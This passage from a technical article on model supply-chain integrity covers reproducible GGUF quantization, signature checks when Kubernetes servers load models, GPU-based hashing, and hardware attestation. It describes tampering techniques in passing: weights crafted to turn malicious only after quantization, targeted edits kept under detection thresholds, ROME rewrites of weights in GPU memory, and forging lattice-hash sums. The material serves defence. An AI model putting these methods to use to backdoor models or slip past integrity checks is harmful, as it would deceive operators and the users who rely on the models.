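        { "name": "example-model-F16.gguf", "digest": { "sha256": "e07b3d..." } },
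        { "name": "imatrix",                "digest": { "sha256": "4c9916..." } },
        { "name": "llama.cpp",              "digest": { "gitCommit": "a83d5e..." } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The first dependency is the root digest from the lab's own OMS signature, which ties the copy to the signed original. The proposed procedure then runs as follows:

1. The quantizer makes the copy with contraction off, signs the record and publishes both, along with the calibration file.
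2. An independent rebuilder fetches the listed inputs and checks their digests.
3. The rebuilder repeats the conversion and compares the result with the published copy.
4. The rebuilder signs a report of a match or a mismatch and enters it in a transparency log.
5. The company looks up the reports for the copy it has downloaded.

The quantizer has to supply the calibration file because a rebuilder may be unable to recreate it. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one using the same model, sample text and stated release. None of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but the differences changed 141 of 335 tensors in the finished copy. Neither the IETF draft nor the bills of materials described earlier require a record of which calibration file the quantizer used.

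The company still has to trust some of the rebuilders. A dishonest quantizer could invent a dozen who all report a match, so the company should count only reports from rebuilders it knows. The log makes a mismatch hard to hide, and any other rebuilder can confirm it. The tool ggufpacker already does part of this by packaging the inputs and publishing attestations that different machines produced the same bytes.

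If a company has enough bandwidth to download the lab's 16-gigabyte model, it is simpler to verify the lab's signature, quantize the model in-house and sign the result for its own servers. This takes about as much work as one rebuild and removes the third party.

### Why not accept a close match?

If honest rebuilds differ slightly, a verifier could accept any copy whose differences look like harmless rounding. Liu and Tsai tested this approach. Between two honest builds of a Q4_K_M file, 0.22% of the weights differed, typically by 0.014 times the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. Changing a weight's quantized code by one step moves the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as far. A verifier could therefore count the weights that have moved suspiciously far.

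The count exposes random tampering only above a threshold, which was 0.02% of the weights when the verifier knew which two builds to compare and about 0.2% when the verifier had to allow for every pair of builds in the study. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, random tampering could alter about two million of them without exceeding the higher threshold.

An attacker who chooses the changes carefully can succeed with much smaller ones. The researchers changed the next word that a model produced for two test prompts while staying below every threshold they had set. An exact comparison would detect such changes, since altering even one bit gives a different digest.

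Checking a random sample of the file doesn't work well either. Suppose an attacker has altered *m* of a model's *N* superblocks and a verifier recomputes *k* of them, chosen at random. The chance of missing every altered one is at most

(1 − *m*/*N*)^*k* ≤ e^(−*km*/*N*)

To keep this chance at or below 5%, the verifier needs a *k* of about 3*N*/*m*. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. If the attacker has altered 100 of them, the verifier has to recompute about 810,000, and if the attacker has altered only one, the verifier has to recompute nearly all of them. The verifier would also have to download the full-precision weights to confirm that they match their digest, so sampling would save little over a complete rebuild.

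### What a perfect match leaves open

A match shows that the copy is a faithful conversion of its inputs, but those inputs may be malicious. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone can prepare full-precision weights that seem harmless until a user quantizes them to GGUF. Nobody has tampered with the quantizer, every rebuilder gets the same bytes, and the signature on the source is valid. Rebuilding from the lab's signed files rules out a third party having prepared the weights this way, but it doesn't protect against the lab itself. The company should therefore run its safety tests on the quantized copy, because tests of the original could miss the problem.

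A dishonest quantizer could also choose a calibration file that makes rounding errors worse where they do the most harm. The signed record would show which file the quantizer used but not whether it was a reasonable choice. The recipe has the same problem, since a quantizer could give too few bits to tensors that need more.

Older copies may stay unverifiable. If the publisher no longer knows which compiler and machine produced a file, nobody can add an accurate record. The practical remedy is to quantize the model again.

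### How far the findings extend

Sampling by popularity suits the census because it covers what people download, but the census is a snapshot of one hub, with one file from each repository. The trial is a much weaker guide to GGUF files in general. Liu and Tsai call the repositories they name best cases because their publisher discloses more than most, so the success rate of seven out of eight is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. All the rebuilt models were also small, with at most seven billion weights.

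Simpler GGUF formats should be easier to verify. A separate quantizer, documented in docs.rs' *rlx gguf*, produces the same bytes as llama.cpp for Q4_0, Q8_0 and three similar formats, but not for the family that includes Q4_K, where it uses a simpler search for scales. This fits Liu and Tsai's explanation, because two programs can more easily produce the same result from a rounding rule than from a search.

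Methods that quantize on a GPU, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may be harder to verify because GPUs can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, as they do in training. The study did not test these methods. Liu and Tsai suggest attestation by trusted hardware where exact rebuilding is impossible.

A lab can avoid much of the problem by quantizing its own models and signing the copies, since users then need to trust only the lab. IBM already makes its own GGUF versions of Granite models, and Moonshot released a four-bit version of its model Kimi K2.6. But people who want to run Kimi K2.6 in llama.cpp still need a conversion. The Hugging Face model card *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* describes one made by a third party. It gives the full recipe under the heading "Secret Recipe" and states that the main version used no calibration file.

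## Checking signatures when a server loads a model

A signature protects only those who check it. The company in the running example might verify its four-bit copy when it arrives, then serve it for a year on machines that download the file again every time they start. Somebody could replace the file at any time during that year, and the first check wouldn't detect it.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines how models reach their servers in Kubernetes. Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, a widely used program for serving models on Kubernetes, and built some of the parts the study evaluates.

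### A download that follows the decision

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are groups of containers that share storage. When somebody requests a new pod, an admission controller can inspect the request and refuse it. This works well for the server's own software because the request identifies a container image by its digest. The controller checks the signature for that digest, and Kubernetes fetches the image that matches it.

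A model usually arrives by a different route:

1. The request gives the model's address, such as a storage bucket or a Hugging Face repository.
2. The admission controller approves the pod.
3. A helper program called the storage initializer downloads whatever it finds at that address.
4. The initializer exits, and the model server loads the files.

The controller decides before the download begins. It could check the files at the address, but an attacker who controls the bucket can swap them before step 3.

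A publisher can also package a model as a container image, which gives KServe four ways to fetch one.

| How the model arrives | What fetches it | Can an admission check cover the bytes that arrive? | Does the machine keep a copy for the next start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in a helper container | Kubernetes' container software | Yes | Yes |
| Image mounted as a storage volume | Kubernetes' container software | Yes | Yes |
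| Image fetched by the initializer | Storage initializer | No | No |
| Loose files from a bucket or hub | Storage initializer | No | No |

Each "yes" in the third column assumes that the request specifies the image by digest. Existing verification tools also need extra configuration to check images mounted as volumes.

More companies may package their models as images for speed than for security. When a 140 GB model was already on the machine as an image, a new server made its first prediction in 11.7 seconds, but with loose files it had to download everything again, which took 40.7 minutes. The first fetch of the packaged model took about twice as long as a plain download. Most models are still loose files, though, and their signatures have to be checked during or after the download.

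### What the server should do when a check fails

Kliukovkin proposes putting the check in the storage initializer, because it is the only part of KServe that every downloaded byte passes through. The initializer would verify OMS signatures, so publishers would not need a new format. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when the study appeared in July 2026.

The company could give the initializer an expected digest, an expected signer or both. A digest rules out any change, but somebody has to update it for every release. A signer's identity lets new releases through automatically, but also lets through everything else that signer has signed, including withdrawn versions and other models. The proposed policy therefore specifies the model as well as the signer and, where possible, the model's version.

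In "enforce" mode, the pod starts only if verification succeeds. A missing signature file counts as a failure because an attacker may have deleted it. An unreachable key server or a crash in the verifier also counts as a failure.

The drawback is that the same attacker can stop new servers from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this, and refusing to start is clearly better than loading a tampered model. A company that cannot tolerate the downtime could keep the last verified copy on its own disks as a fallback, as long as the server checks that copy's digest too.

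There is also a "warn" mode, which starts the server even if the signature check fails and records the failure. It offers no protection and is meant for companies still finding out which of their models lack signatures. Only cluster administrators could switch a team between modes, so a team could not turn enforcement off on its own.

### How much delay the check adds

Kliukovkin timed SHA-256 on files the size of models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, at 16 bits per weight.

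| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash while downloading | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Download, then hash | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added almost no time. Hashing the larger file after the download added 53.4%, or about 20 minutes. The test machine had 32 GB of memory, so it could keep the smaller file in memory between downloading and hashing but had to read the larger one back from disk.

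These results come from a slow disk, limited to 125 mebibytes per second. The large download ran at about 63 MB per second, and one processor core can hash many times faster. On a server with fast storage and a fast network, hashing could become the slowest step and noticeably lengthen loading. The study also left out the signature check itself, though that takes the same time for a model of any size.

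Hashing a model as it downloads adds less overhead, but someone has to build the hashing into the downloader. Installing the model-signing library is not enough, because it hashes a folder that is already on disk.

### Between the check and the use

In Kliukovkin's design, the verified files are in a folder that every container in the pod may be able to reach. A malicious container, or an administrator with access to the pod, could change the files after they are verified but before the server reads them. Security engineers call this interval a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The design gives the model server read-only access and depends on the other containers being trustworthy.

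The model server also reloads files without a check if it crashes and Kubernetes restarts only its container, because the initializer does not run again. Hashing during the download has a smaller weakness, because it covers the bytes received over the network and not the ones the server later reads from disk.

An attacker can also change the weights after the server has loaded them. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory with ROME, the editing technique that produced PoisonGPT. The files on disk don't change, so checking them again would not reveal the edit. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells software that traces each GPU operation to the code that requested it. They describe detecting the weight changes themselves as ongoing research.

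The attacker already has code running inside the model server and could probably alter the answers in simpler ways, so operators should verify the server's software and its Python packages as strictly as the model.

### Hashing a terabyte

A company that wants to check a model at every start needs fast hashing. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs, estimates that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, one after another. That works out at 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. At 2 GB per second, a 1 TB model takes

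1,000 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 500 s

or a little over eight minutes.

If the publisher signed the model in one-gigabyte shards, several cores can hash the shards in parallel. At half a second per shard, sixteen cores hash 1,000 shards in 63 rounds, or 31.5 seconds, and hashing the list of digests takes no noticeable time. But a model this large usually comes as about fifty 20 GB files, and the same cores could hash those whole in four rounds of ten seconds, or 40 seconds. Sharding therefore matters most when all the weights are in a single file.

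Sixteen cores at this speed consume 32 GB per second, more than most storage can supply. With *N* for the size of the model, *p* for the number of cores, *h* for the speed of each and *b* for the speed of the storage, the time is roughly

max(*N*/*ph*, *N*/*b*)

A drive that reads 7 GB per second takes 143 seconds to read 1 TB, no matter how many cores the server has. The disk in Kliukovkin's test would take more than two hours.

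Hashing time also depends on the hash function. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, takes up to 26 seconds on a processor. At that speed, hashing 1 TB would take about 50 minutes. SHA-256 is much faster because modern processors have special instructions for it.

### Sentry: hashing weights in GPU memory

The weights have to end up in GPU memory anyway, and a GPU can hash thousands of blocks at once. Checking them there also removes the opportunity to swap the file between the check and the load. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, does this in four steps:

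1. Load the weights into GPU memory.
2. Divide them into blocks of 8,192 bytes and have a separate GPU thread hash each block.
3. Hash the digests in pairs until one remains. This is a Merkle tree, like the one in Rekor's log.
4. Check the publisher's signature on the final digest.

PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory. Sentry can copy them into one continuous stretch before hashing them, but that temporarily doubles the memory the model needs. It can also compute a separate digest for each layer, which is useful when fine-tuning has changed only some of them. The quickest method in most tests leaves the layers in place, and each thread looks up its block's location in a table.

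Gan and Ghodsi ran this method on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and found it 11 to 269 times faster than ordinary hashing on a 64-core AMD Threadripper processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3 on GPT2-XL. With SHA-256, which the model-signing library normally uses, the GPU was at most about 30 times faster. The baseline hashed each model as a single stream, so it presumably used only one of the 64 cores. A processor hashing the same tree on all its cores might come close to the GPU's speed for SHA-256.

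The models tested had at most 1.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Sentry also supports GPUDirect, an NVIDIA technology that moves data from storage to the GPU without passing through the main processor's memory. The tests ran GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that still uses that memory, so they do not show its full benefit.

### Checking a shuffled dataset

Training programs shuffle their data and often mix several sources, so a hash that depends on the order of the items is awkward. For datasets, Sentry uses a lattice hash, which digests each item separately and adds the results:

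D = h(*M*1) + h(*M*2) + … + h(*Mk*) mod *q*

If the digests of three images are 37, 85 and 62, and *q* is 100, the sum is 184, which leaves a remainder of 84 when divided by *q*. Adding the digests in any order gives the same result. Sentry keeps a running sum for each source as the data passes through the GPU. In one test, this check took 13% of the data-loading time for an image dataset and 5% for a text dataset. Hashing on the CPU took 41% and 76%, respectively.

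The sum is complete only after the program has read the whole dataset. If training starts before then, the model may already have learned from a tampered item when the signature check fails, and the company may have to discard that work. To avoid this, the company can check the data in a separate pass before training.

Adding digests also makes forgery easier. In the small example, an attacker could swap the images with digests 37 and 85 for two with digests 50 and 72 without changing the total. Real lattice hashes prevent this with very long digests. Sentry follows the design in Meta's Folly library but shortens the digest from the normal 2,048 bytes to 64. By the usual estimate for attacks on such sums, an attacker who can make tiny changes to about a million items would then need roughly 2^45 steps to match a signed digest, which is feasible. Sentry offers both lattice hashing and a Merkle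 tree for models, and the Merkle tree is the safer choice because it does not have this problem.

### Intel's framework, and what both systems ask users to trust

Spoczynski and Melara's framework also builds a Merkle tree, using SHA-256 or SHA-384 on Intel's Xe GPUs. If a model does not fit in GPU memory, the framework hashes it one piece at a time and keeps only the digests. Spoczynski and Melara put the improvement over SHA-256 on a CPU at "from minutes to seconds" for a 100 GB model.

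That is plausible, but they also cite a delay of under a millisecond per gigabyte, which is not. It would require hashing more than 1,000 GB per second, and they say the connection that carries data to the GPU handles only 32 GB per second. A terabyte would take at least 31 seconds to arrive, so the faster figure could apply only to weights already on the GPU.

The framework is supposed to hash and run the model on the same chip so that an attacker can't swap the model between the check and its use. The paper's Python example still allows a swap, because it reads the file, hashes it on the GPU and then loads the model from disk again.

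| | Sentry | Intel's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Hash construction | Merkle tree with SHA-256, SHA-3 or BLAKE2b, or a lattice hash | Merkle tree with SHA-256 or SHA-384 |
| Hardware | NVIDIA GPUs, mainly the RTX A6000 | Intel Xe GPUs |
| Baseline | Single-stream hashing on an AMD Threadripper | SHA-256 on an ordinary processor |
| Speed for models | 11 to 269 times the baseline with the in-place method | Seconds instead of minutes for 100 GB |
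| What users must newly trust | The GPU, its driver and the hashing code | The same, and later Intel's hardware isolation |

A compromised GPU driver could return the expected digest for any weights. Intel's framework is meant to address this eventually with TDX Connect, which extends the processor's protected area to the GPU, but hardware support was not ready in October 2025. Sentry also copies the private key into GPU memory when it signs a model. The risk is modest for a one-use Sigstore key but larger for a key that lasts for years.

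Neither system can check the weights against the lab's existing OMS signature, because the root of a tree over weights in GPU memory differs from the SHA-256 digest of `model.safetensors`. The lab would have to sign that root as well. The tokenizer and chat template never go to the GPU, so the server still has to check them in the ordinary way.

### Deciding which signed models may run

A company that verifies signatures also needs a rule about whose signatures count. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the model validation operator, an add-on that enforces such a rule before a pod starts. For the lab's original model, an abridged rule might look like this:

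```
kind: ModelValidation
spec:
  config:
    sigstoreConfig:
      certificateIdentity: "https://github.com/example-lab/training/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main"
      certificateOidcIssuer: "https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
  model:
    path: /models/example-model
    signaturePath: /models/example-model/model.sig
```

When somebody creates a pod with a certain label, the operator adds a container that runs before the model server. This container checks the model with Sigstore's model-signing tool. If the check fails, the pod does not start.

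The label is a weak point, because a pod without it starts unchecked. The operator reads the label only when somebody creates the pod, so adding it later has no effect on that pod. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* guide describes a similar default in a separate tool that verifies container images. That tool checks only the parts of a cluster that have opted in, but an administrator can make it check everything not explicitly exempt. A company should do the equivalent for models, because an attacker or a hurried colleague will leave the label off.

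Sigstore introduced the operator as an early alpha version that supported only one rule in each namespace (a division of a cluster, often one per team). Red Hat now packages it for its own customers. The operator checks files that are already in the pod's storage and doesn't download them itself, so it has to hash them in a separate pass.

A rule can also depend on what a model is. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, built a cluster with no outside network connection, where models arrive as container images. Its policy, written for the admission controller Kyverno, requires four things:

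1. The image comes from the internal registry, and the request names it by digest.
2. The cluster's operator has signed it.
3. It has a bill of materials signed with the same key.
4. That bill of materials gives the licence as Apache 2.0 or MIT.

The cluster refused a model that the operator had signed with the trusted key, because the model's bill of materials listed version 3 of the GPL, which is not one of the two permitted licences. Mikhalev tests the policy every day with seven pods. The cluster must admit one and refuse the other six, each for the rule it breaks. Daily tests like these would have caught a fault like the one in version 1.0 of the model-signing tool, which reported success after a failed check.

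A wrong entry in the signed list would still pass the check. The same method works for other evidence, such as a security scan or the signed verification summary described earlier.

If a company wants to ban pickle files, configuring the model server to load only safetensors or GGUF files is safer than searching the signed manifest for names that suggest pickle. File names are unreliable because PyTorch files that end in `.bin` or `.pt` often contain pickle data, and an attacker can rename any file.

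### When the user never holds the files

The company's customers see only the answers to their questions, never the model, so they have nothing to hash. The company could verify the signed copy and then serve a cheaper model. Sharif lists such silent substitution among the threats that the IETF draft is meant to address, and proposes that providers sign each answer. But a dishonest provider can sign an answer from the wrong model just as easily.

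Hardware attestation gives the customer evidence beyond the provider's word. The server runs in a trusted execution environment, the kind of isolated hardware that Atlas uses for training. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how the processor signs a report containing a measurement, a digest of the software the environment started with. The signing key can be traced to the processor's manufacturer, much as a certificate can be traced to its authority.

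The GPU needs a report of its own. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), attestation of an NVIDIA Hopper GPU shows that the chip is genuine and running in its protected mode. That leaves open which model the chip is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) fills the gap by having the protected software hash the weights once at startup and include the digest in every later report. A customer could then check the server like this:

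1. Send the server a random number that nobody has used before.
2. Receive a signed report with that number, the software's measurement and the digest of the weights.
3. Check that the signature leads back to the chip maker and that the number is the right one, which rules out an old report.
4. Compare the measurement with that of software the customer trusts.
5. Compare the digest with one that the model's publisher has signed.

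Much depends on step 4, because the processor attests to the software's identity but not its behaviour. Somebody has to confirm that this program uses the weights it hashed to produce its answers. Ideally the source code is public and anyone can rebuild it to get the same measurement. For step 5, the digest has to come from a signed statement about the same files in the same form, which for the four-bit copy means a statement from the quantizer.

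Running a model this way slows it only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard that uses attestation for a different purpose, to let customers run a model without being able to copy its weights. For example, a lab might want to let a bank run its model on the bank's own servers. The lab sends the weights encrypted, along with a Weight Custody Manifest that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the software that may decrypt them. The lab and the custodian of the decryption key both sign the manifest.

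Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, and Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describe how a server obtains the key:

1. The server asks the custodian's key broker for a challenge that works only once.
2. The processor, and the GPU if the manifest requires it, produce signed evidence. This ties together the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary public key.
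3. The broker checks the evidence, confirms that nobody has revoked the hardware's certificates, and looks for the measurement in the manifest.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read it.

Someone who intercepts a genuine server's evidence and passes it on gains nothing, because only that server can read the reply. The server must renew its permission regularly, and if it fails to, it must stop serving and erase the key. Any software update changes the measurement, so the lab has to approve the new version before the bank can install it.

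For a remote user, the manifest ties the server to particular weights. The broker has verified that approved software on approved hardware received the key to that model, and an optional link to OMS connects the weights to the publisher's signature. The bank's customers learn this only if they receive and check the evidence, or trust the broker's operator to have checked it. The standard was designed mainly to protect the lab.

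So far there is little public evidence of how well it works. Siddique ran the published example with an approved measurement and an altered one, and the broker released the key only for the approved one. But that example uses invented evidence and a placeholder key, and loads no model. The standard's 91 conformance tests also use invented certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds.

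Attestation moves trust from the company that runs the server to the companies that made its chips. Intel, AMD or NVIDIA could sign false evidence or lose control of the keys that genuine evidence depends on. Pogorelec points out that customers cannot tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from a chip, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing hardware. A provider that runs its own servers is well placed to attempt such an attack because it has physical access to the chips. Attestation therefore protects customers better against a remote intruder, or a provider that wants to save money by using a cheaper model, than against a provider willing to physically attack its own hardware.
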